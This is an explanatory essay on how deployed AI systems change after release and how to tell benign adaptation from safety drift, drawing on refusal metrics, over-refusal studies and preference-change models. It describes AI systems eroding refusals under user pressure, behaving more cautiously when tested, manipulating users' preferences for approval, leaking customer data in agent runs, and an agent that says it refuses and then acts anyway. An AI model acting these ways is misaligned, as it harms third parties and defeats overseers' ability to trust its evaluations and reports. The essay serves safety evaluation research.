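# Telling benign adaptation from safety drift in AI systems that learn after release

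## How a deployed AI system comes to change

An AI system can keep changing after its developer has released it. A chatbot may store facts about a user and draw on them the following week. The maker of a coding assistant may retrain it on how programmers react to its suggestions. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, may save a procedure that worked and use it again. These are all examples of learning after release, which is any lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its own use, whether the change is in the model's weights, a memory or a tool. An update is a single step of such change, such as a new set of weights or a new memory entry.

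People mostly want updates, because a system that learns their habits and stops repeating its errors serves them better. But developers need some behaviours, called safety properties, to persist whatever else the system learns. These include refusing to help with weapons and disagreeing with a user who is wrong. An update can unintentionally weaken a safety property. How this can happen depends on how language models learn.

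### Weights and training

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, made up of many simple units connected to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start random. *Teaching AI to learn*, a primer from the AI publication Transformer, explains that learning consists of adjusting them until inputs lead to useful outputs. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

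Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change every weight in the model or train only a few new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added layers, which requires much less computing power.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then shifts the main model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Refusal training can use either method. Developers collect harmful requests and reward the model for declining them, and they usually mix in harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can learn to decline too much.

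To say how far training has moved a model, researchers commonly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. A language model gives a probability to each possible output x. Write P(x) for the probabilities of the updated model and Q(x) for those of a reference model, the fixed and already evaluated version that serves as the point of comparison. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. The figure is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the updated model favours outputs that the reference model thought unlikely. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, so that the model pays a price for straying.

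KL divergence measures the size of a change but does not measure whether the change matters. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 98 times in 100 and the updated model refuses it 90 times. Counting only two outcomes, refusing and complying, the divergence is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.02), or about 0.08. The divergence is the same for a model that used to open with "Hello" 98 times in 100 and now does so 90 times.

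New training also tends to overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large ones. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports a similar problem at the information company Thomson Reuters, where simple LoRA fine-tuning improved the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse. This happened even though LoRA left all the original weights in place, so preserving those weights evidently does not guarantee that a model will keep its old behaviour.

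### The model that was tested and the model in use

Most safety testing assumes that the model people use is the one the testers examined. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer has frozen the weights, conversations don't change them, even when a user praises an answer. Developers do collect feedback and train successors, but they do so separately and can test each successor before it replaces the last. A government institute can therefore test a model and write a report that stays accurate until the next version.

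Many methods for making models safe, including RLHF and its relatives, also assume a single static base model, as the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out.

The Oxford piece uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what changes. In the familiar version, developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, freeze its weights, have it evaluated and release it. Programmers work with the same CodeBot for months. Eventually the developers gather feedback, train CodeBot 2, test it and release it.

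If this CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March. It will also repeat a mistake even after a hundred corrections. A hypothetical second version keeps learning after release. Developers train, evaluate and deploy it as before, but its weights change each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the weights differ from the ones that passed the evaluation, and there is no later step at which anyone tests a successor.

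Before release, evaluators found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and CodeBot learns more about how to exploit software from them. Other users object when it refuses, saying they are professionals testing a client's defences. Many of them are telling the truth, or are just annoyed developers who want to finish a job. If CodeBot's updates follow user satisfaction, it learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and over thousands of exchanges it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.

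CodeBot might also start to behave more cautiously when it encounters the formal phrasing and systematic probing typical of tests than it does in ordinary use. Even a fresh evaluation would then be misleading. Constant testing creates another problem, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests.

CodeBot is a thought experiment and includes no measurements. Its most persuasive part is its account of weakening refusals, which requires only a reward for pleasing users and a model whose refusals can change. Today's models meet the second condition because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses, their refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to isolate them. However, the scenario depends on updates being released without checks, and developers can choose to check them first.

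### Where the change is stored

Continual learning is the research field's name for learning without starting over. The Oxford piece applies the term only to changes in weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly and distinguishes three levels by where the change is stored.

At the first level, only the conversation changes. The model reads the earlier turns along with each new message, up to the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so its earlier answers affect its later ones. The second level adds an external store that the system can write to and consult later. Examples include chatbot memories, the files of skills that agents keep, and the document collections that a system searches before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The weights stay the same,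 and only the text given to the model changes. At the third level, the weights or another part of the system itself change.

| Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the session ends | The user in that conversation | Start a new conversation |
| External store | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes the entry | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Delete the entry |
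| Weights | Across all sessions, until further training or a rollback | One customer with a separate copy, or every user of a shared model | Restore an earlier copy; no reliable way to remove one lesson |

Change of the first kind is too short-lived to count as learning after release, but it can still do damage. Long conversations can already weaken a model's refusals.

Deleting a bad stored entry may not undo its effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stored content biases what a system retrieves next and can reinforce itself, so by the time someone finds the entry, the system may have written others that build on it. A developer that has kept an old copy of the weights can restore it (Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists), but a rollback discards everything the model has learned since,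 both useful and harmful. LoRA makes a rollback somewhat easier because removing the extra layers restores the base model, but removing a single bad habit from those layers is as hard as it is anywhere else.

All three levels of change alter the system's internal state, which Pacchiardi and colleagues write as z(s,t) after turn t of session s. This state includes the system's past inputs, memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p( · | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value, so the distribution depends only on the input, and one set of test results holds for every user on every day. In a learning system the distribution for the same input can change from one month to the next. Two customers who start with identical copies can end up with systems that behave differently from each other and from the one the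 evaluators tested.

### Capability and propensity

No one can directly test a state made up of billions of numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow a solution from psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits rather than by their full life histories. Their behavioural profile of an AI system has two parts, capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead or assisting with chemical synthesis. Propensities, also called dispositions, are what it tends to do in given conditions, such as how often it refuses, how honest it is, and how it makes decisions.

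Two of CodeBot's problems show the difference. It gained a capability from security researchers, and its propensity to say yes grew. Either can change without the other. A model may be able to write malware and never do it. A system could also keep refusing 98 of every 100 dangerous requests and still become more dangerous because the two answers it does give are now competent, a change that a test counting refusals would miss.

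A profile leaves out particular facts the system has memorised, such as a customer's billing record, and the system's tools and permissions. Both also affect what the system does. For example, the same model with the same tendencies can do more harm once it has access to a company's payment system.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

The weights of the largest general-purpose models still appear to stay fixed after release. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the weights behind a given model identifier never change and that an updated model gets a new identifier. But new models now arrive more often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). Google released four variants of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build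 Itself*. Users of these services get a different model every few weeks, but each change is a separate release that a developer can test.

A service can also change while each model's weights stay fixed. Some of Anthropic's older model names point to whichever dated version is newest. The company also reserves the right to change the systems around a model, including the router that decides where a request goes. Those systems can matter a good deal for safety. According to Last Week in AI, Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the model a user selects is sometimes not the one that answers.

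Memory features are in everyday use. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Agents accumulate knowledge mainly as text, such as notes, wikis and skill files, according to Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026).

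Some narrow AI products already update their weights after release. According to the Oxford piece, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models by January 2026, and in May Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after release as a research subject. But the coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and, after a round of tests, ships new weights as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their definition of continual learning, but that distinction matters little when versions can be released hours apart. Microsoft offers companies a similar option to keep training their own tuned model on feedback, according to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026).

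Several start-ups now sell models that learn from a single customer's material. One of them, Engram, launched in June 2026 with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, the note-taking company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey (Quartz, 2026). AI Engineer's *Engram*, a company profile from August, lists the Notion and Harvey products as in development and the Microsoft work as a pilot.

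Engram's experiments combine two of the storage places, notes and weights. Its researchers gave a model a fixed set of notes about a workspace, in one case a synthetic law firm with about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of documents, and then used reinforcement learning to train the model's weights so that it used the notes better. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three workspaces. The trained model kept an advantage over an untrained one even after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned a general way of using notes rather than just memorising these ones. The reward measured only accuracy and cost, so it would not have shown whether the model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

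Noeri, a newer entrant, offers companies AI systems that "keep learning from real work" (Noeri, *The plural of intelligence*). The computer scientist Yejin Choi, one of the two people behind Noeri, had warned at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that learn after deployment, Transformer reported.

Models that continuously update their own weights as they run are still mostly confined to research. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module that adjusts its weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen. Another Google proposal, Nested Learning, gives a model some layers that change immediately and others that hold steady. HOPE, the test model built on it, had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading commercial model. Google Research's *The sleep framework* has since proposed another method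 for retaining knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu said that people still have to prepare the data such a model learns from, and that when several learning systems run side by side, it becomes hard to tell which one is making mistakes.

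## What makes a change benign or corrosive

CodeBot refused fewer requests, and its users were more satisfied as a result. Whether the system improved depends on which requests it stopped refusing, and satisfaction scores don't show this. To judge the change, a developer needs a list of the behaviours the system must keep and a limit on how much each may degrade.

### The definitions

A benign adaptation is a change that serves users better and leaves every required safety property within its agreed limit. Corrosive drift is a change, usually gradual and unintended, that weakens a required safety property beyond its limit.

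To apply these definitions, a developer chooses a measure of failure h for each safety property, such as the share of weapons requests that the system answers. The developer also sets a margin m, the largest increase in h that is tolerable. An update is acceptable on that property if

h(updated) − h(reference) ≤ m.

An update is a benign adaptation if it serves users better and passes on every safety property, and corrosive if it fails on even one, however much users gain elsewhere. Some changes are neither, such as an update that leaves safety intact but makes the system worse at its job.

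Each update has to be compared with the reference model rather than the previous version. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each weekly update raises the failure rate by half a point. Every update passes when compared with the one before it, even though the total increase over the reference model exceeds the margin by the fifth update and reaches 5 points by the tenth.

Both definitions describe a change, not a level of safety, so a model that was dangerous at release can adapt benignly and still be dangerous.

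### Data, intentions and satisfied users

Harmless training data does not guarantee that a safety property has survived, and neither do the developer's good intentions or users' satisfaction.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic dialogues and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy, even though nothing in the dialogues is objectionable. Conversely, refusal training uses harmful requests and makes a system more likely to refuse them.

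Intentions don't reliably show whether a change is benign either. An attacker could send a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions to shift what a learning system refuses. A well-meant change can also have unintended effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. The extra mentions were harmless, but rewarding one trait had changed another that seemed unrelated.

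User satisfaction can rise while a safety property weakens, as in the CodeBot scenario, or fall while the property holds. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and expected this to frustrate legitimate users, which it did. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, on customers who wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. Complaints like these are good evidence that a system blocks too much, but they don't show how many dangerous requests the blocks stop.

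### Why one summary figure is not enough

Take 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. The table compares an original model with three possible updates.

| Version | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 900) | Total refusals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 90 | 185 | 905 |
| A | 95 | 45 | 140 | 950 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 140 | 860 |
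| C | 70 | 20 | 90 | 950 |

Total refusals fall from 185 to 140 in both versions A and B, so a developer who tracked only that total could not tell them apart. A is an improvement because it answers 45 harmless requests that the original refused, whereas B answers 45 more harmful requests and is no more useful to anyone else.

Counting correct decisions separates A from B but not from C. A and C both make 950 correct decisions, even though A answers 5 harmful requests and C answers 30. The developer could give harmful requests more weight in the total, but whatever the weight, enough convenience would still make up for a dangerous answer. Setting a separate limit for each safety property prevents this.

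The problem gets worse when harmful requests are rarer than one in ten. If the same 100 harmful requests were among 100,000 requests, with the same refusal rates, the original model would refuse 10,085 requests and version B would refuse 10,040. The total would drop by less than half of one percent, even though B answers half of the harmful requests.

### Measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance

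Developers therefore need to measure at least two rates. Under the working definition in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a model over-refuses when it denies a query that sounds harmful but is benign. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic one. A model can also answer a toxic prompt safely, for instance by correcting its premise, so its harmful compliance rate can be lower than the share of toxic prompts it does not refuse.

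Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.032, so the first did not help predict the second. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts on one benchmark but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and complying with 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. With only 21 models, a true correlation of 0.4 in either direction would also fit the data, but the extreme cases show that a high refusal rate does not prove a model is safe.

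Comparing different models does not show what happens when a developer adjusts one of them. In that case, improving one of the two rates often does worsen the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite. As an agent without its production safeguards, that model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) at the highest rate of the models tested, and refused malicious requests at the lowest. This tradeoff isn't inevitable, however. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests safely and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These were all new releases rather than systems learning in use, but an update after release could change the rates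 in the same ways.

Some standard over-refusal tests have become too easy to show much change. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the main public tests in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, which is newer and more adversarial. A developer who tested updates only on XSTest would see little difference between a model that often over-refuses and one that rarely does.

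Jordan also found that a single refusal rate can combine refusals from several components. Many services place a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, in front of the main model. Across 7,664 prompts, the classifier stopped Opus 5 from answering 794 times, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. On the OR-Bench-Hard collection of harmless prompts, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. If the over-refusal rate fell after an update, the model's own tendency to refuse might not have changed.

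Counting refusals by their opening words causes further errors. That method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges who considered the whole answer put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then helps. The method also missed many of Opus 5's refusals, because that model tends to decline in a conversational way.

Refusal also comes in degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale of five grades, from a direct answer to a response that refuses to discuss even safe related topics and may scold the user. Grade 2 covers both hedged, partial help and a polite refusal with a safe alternative. Suppose an update moves a model's responses to weapons requests from clear refusals (grade 3) to partial help (grade 2). A yes-or-no count could miss the change, depending on which grades the developer counted as refusals.

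### Users who object to a refusal

The definitions are easy to apply to versions A and B because someone has already labeled the requests harmful or harmless. A system that learns from its users has no such labels and has to rely on how people react.

Suppose 1,000 of CodeBot's users object to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals, and 980 are telling the truth. Judged by user satisfaction, a model that learns to give way will be right 98% of the time, but it will help the other 20 users do what the refusal was there to prevent. The share who are lying will also grow, because objecting is easy and people with bad aims will do it once they notice that it works.

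The system could also learn something benign from the same data. If most of the 980 were asking for harmless things, it should learn to answer those requests at once, before anyone has to object. It should not learn to comply whenever someone objects. A developer can tell these lessons apart by following known harmful requests with a claim of good purpose and counting how often the updated model then complies. Anthropic's testers look for something similar. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

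Even this is not enough for dual-use requests. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, and no amount of learning from conversations gives the system a reliable way to tell them apart.

### A security team and a blunter tone

A security team has good reason to want fewer refusals, because refusals get in the way of its defensive work, and the change is benign if it applies only to that team. If the developer instead retrains a shared model on the team's feedback, the change becomes corrosive for the service, because every other customer also gets the looser model.

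Anthropic handles this by offering two products to different users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic checks applicants' identities and sets a different limit for them, so the decision does not rest on a claim made in conversation. Because the safeguards are outside the model's weights, Anthropic can withdraw the looser access without retraining.

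Even within the team, loosening the limit on one property does not justify loosening the others. A model that learns to help with exploits might also become more willing to help with biological weapons, which nobody on the team requested. The developer has to measure every property on the list after the update, including those the update was not meant to change.

Suppose one user asks for a blunter tone and the system starts using it with everyone. The change is an improvement within that user's own memory file, but across the whole service it gives other people something they did not ask for and may dislike. It is corrosive drift only if it weakens a required safety property. Bluntness by itself usually doesn't, but it could if the list of required properties includes careful treatment of people in distress, and the goblin case is a reason to check. Agents have the same problem of scope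 when they reuse a stored procedure outside the task it came from.

Applying the definitions to a real update requires knowing whom it reaches, who had the authority to approve it, what else changed along with it, and whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility is the easiest of these to overrate. Deleting a memory or restoring old weights may return the system to its earlier state, but it doesn't undo what the system did in the meantime. A week of unwanted bluntness does little harm, but if the system spent that week giving out instructions for a pathogen, a rollback won't take them back from the people who received them. Being able to reverse an update is a reason for lighter checks only when the harm it could do is also reversible.

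### Safety drift within a single run

Some researchers use "safety drift" for a different problem, in which the system learns nothing lasting. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines it as a sequence of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together produce an unsafe outcome. In the paper's example, an agent is told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends the summary, along with the raw customer data, through an external email service. A check on each separate step would probably have approved all of them.

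Dhodapkar and Pishori track three things as an agent works: the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They use these to assign one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation, and estimate how likely an agent is to move from each level to the others at every step. They recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks and 80 of 100 on data handling ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 on system administration and 2 of 67 on debugging.

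The 100% figure is probably too high. The labels depend mostly on which tools and files an agent used, and the labelling system could not check whether the agent had removed the personal details before sending an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows largely from their model, in which exposure to data and use of tools can only go up and a violation is permanent. Real tasks end, and most of the debugging runs ended safely.

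In their comparison of monitors on 72 test runs, one that tracked accumulated risk caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. An AI judge that examined one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, use "safety drift" for a different failure, in which an agent says it refuses and then acts against its refusal. They asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent called this unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to run code to delete the record. The experiment had only four tasks, and its models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Still, it shows a weakness in counting refusals, because a test that checked only the agent's text would have recorded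 this run as safe.

A frozen model can fail in either of these ways, and at the same rate all year. Corrosive drift happens between runs and would show up as a rise in that rate. Suppose an agent leaks data in 5 of 100 runs on a fixed set of tasks in January and in 20 of 100 in June. Each leak is safety drift within a run, and the increase is corrosive drift. Each kind of drift can also cause the other. For example, if an agent saves the steps of a run that leaked data as a reusable skill, the failure becomes a lasting change.

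### Who writes the list

A critic could object that this distinction depends on the list of required safety properties. A developer who writes the list can reclassify corrosive drift as benign adaptation by removing a property from it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for example, reports that after an update in August 2026, Fable 5's classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. If the required property was "block nearly all biology", this update weakened it severely, but if the property was "block harmful and dual-use biology", the same update may have preserved it and removed a good deal of over-refusal.

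The terms are relative, as the objection says. So is "defect", which engineers apply to a part that departs from its specification, and the word is useful even when people disagree about the specification. Once there is a list of properties to preserve, whether an update preserves them is a factual question that outsiders can test. The list must come before the update, and the learning process must not be able to edit it. Users' approval can't change it either, particularly when the system may have influenced what they want. A developer can still drop a property, but must do so openly and identify who made the decision, so that others can dispute it.

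Anthropic's August update partly meets this standard. Its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to set out benign uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use requests. The announcement is no more precise than "generally". It includes a figure for the diversions removed but none for the harmful requests that now get through, so readers can't weigh the benefit to users against any loss of protection.

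A list can also be too coarse. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that Airavata's harmful compliance reached 8.99% on prompts about mental disability. An average over all groups hides both problems, so an update could make either one worse and still pass unless whoever wrote the list chose to count those groups separately.

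Even with an agreed list, people can disagree about measurement. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges from different model families grade the same answers, the judges gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Over-refusal is thus easier to measure, and a developer who relies on the more consistent measure will tend to make the system refuse less.

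## When a user's own change of mind should count

A user who objects to a change in an AI system in January may welcome it by June. One proposal is to go by the later view, so that a change is acceptable if the person it affects comes to prefer it. The proposal appeals to anyone who doubts that developers know better than users what is good for them, and ordinary personalisation already comes close to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant takes the preferences it currently infers for a user as its target. If the assistant keeps updating those inferences, it always follows the user's latest preferences.

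### The argument from later approval

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of an adaptation is to serve the user.
2. What serves a competent adult is, for the most part, what that person wants.
3. When a person's wants change, the present ones have authority and the old ones lapse.
4. So if a user now prefers the changed system, the change served that user.

The first premise follows from the definition of a benign adaptation. The second has exceptions, such as addiction, but works well enough for matters like tone and format. The third is common sense in ordinary life. For example, a waiter should bring olives to a customer who used to hate them but now asks for them.

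The main objection is to the third premise, because the system may have produced the preference that it now satisfies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. By the argument above, the assistant served her well, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her contentment is weak evidence that it served her well, because the assistant would have produced that contentment whether or not the diet was good for her.

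*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the general point that if a system can change how strongly people want things, or which options seem possible to them, their use of it is not independent evidence that it benefits them. The stronger the system's influence, the more evidence its developer needs beyond usage.

Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that the change served the user. It would not justify weakening a safety property, because many safety properties protect other people.

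### A model of changing wants

Carroll and colleagues state the objection mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability given by a transition function T. A reward function R(s, a, s′), which never changes, scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

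A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The full model is

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. The transition function is now T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can score well with one version of the person and badly with another. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every version the person could become.

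Their simplest example has a user called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates a step +10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. One exposure turns him into a believer, who rates a step +100 if the system shows him a conspiracy theory and −100 if it does nothing. He reverts if the system stops showing them. Over ten steps the totals are as follows.

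| Who scores the ten steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob as a believer | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | +100 |

The bottom row applies to a system trained on Bob's reactions as they come in. If it changes him, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the nine that follow. A system that planned only two steps ahead would do better to leave him alone (20 against 0), but from three steps onwards it does better to change him (100 against 30 at three steps). It changes Bob because his wants are one more part of the world that its actions affect, even though nobody told it to. Experiments have since found language models responding to this incentive by learning to manipulate users for approval.

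Philosophers and economists dispute whether the scores of two different Bobs can be treated as amounts on a common scale. A defender of the bottom row could argue that Bob really is better off as a believer if the numbers are right, but only by assuming such a scale. Carroll and colleagues add that scores learned from real people's feedback are too unreliable to support the comparison.

They also give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, any formula that uses only the scores must give the trainer and the conspiracy feed the same verdict. Any reason to treat them differently must come from something the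 model leaves out, such as whether the new beliefs are true or whether Diana agreed to be influenced.

### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step. Two more of their examples show the failures. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life. In the other, clickbait pleases a reader briefly but leaves them disillusioned with everything the feed recommends.

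| Notion | Whose scores count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes Bob, because the believer gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Changes Bob even if there is only one step, since the believer does all the judging |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
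| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot help anyone improve on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how their wants would naturally develop | Often allows only inaction, so the trainer may never nudge Diana |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
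| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct, such as a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction, for Bob and Diana alike |

Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF is more like final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery scores as well as one that is right. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then optimises for them is using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question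 them. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he may repeat the same ones.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Planning two steps ahead protects Bob, but planning one step ahead produces clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Long horizons are dangerous too. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which only one change in the person is possible and it is permanent. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterwards can exceed the best average available without it.

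ParetoUD, their own proposal, is the most cautious rule. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of version θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making it worse for another. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies this rule, which makes it trivial. That is not quite right. Inaction always meets the first condition, but it fails the second as soon as some policy helps one version of the person and harms none. Their practical complaint is sound, though, because a person with many possible selves will usually have one who objects.

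All of these failures come from small invented examples, which show that each rule can go wrong but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even though they have no theory of whose judgement counts.

### Revision or instability

The eight rules assume that the developer knows what the person wants at each moment. But the developer sees only the person's answers and choices, which also vary for trivial reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much those answers and choices vary when people make moral judgements.

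The study's participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, and sessions were about two days apart. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people would not remember them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

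Participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

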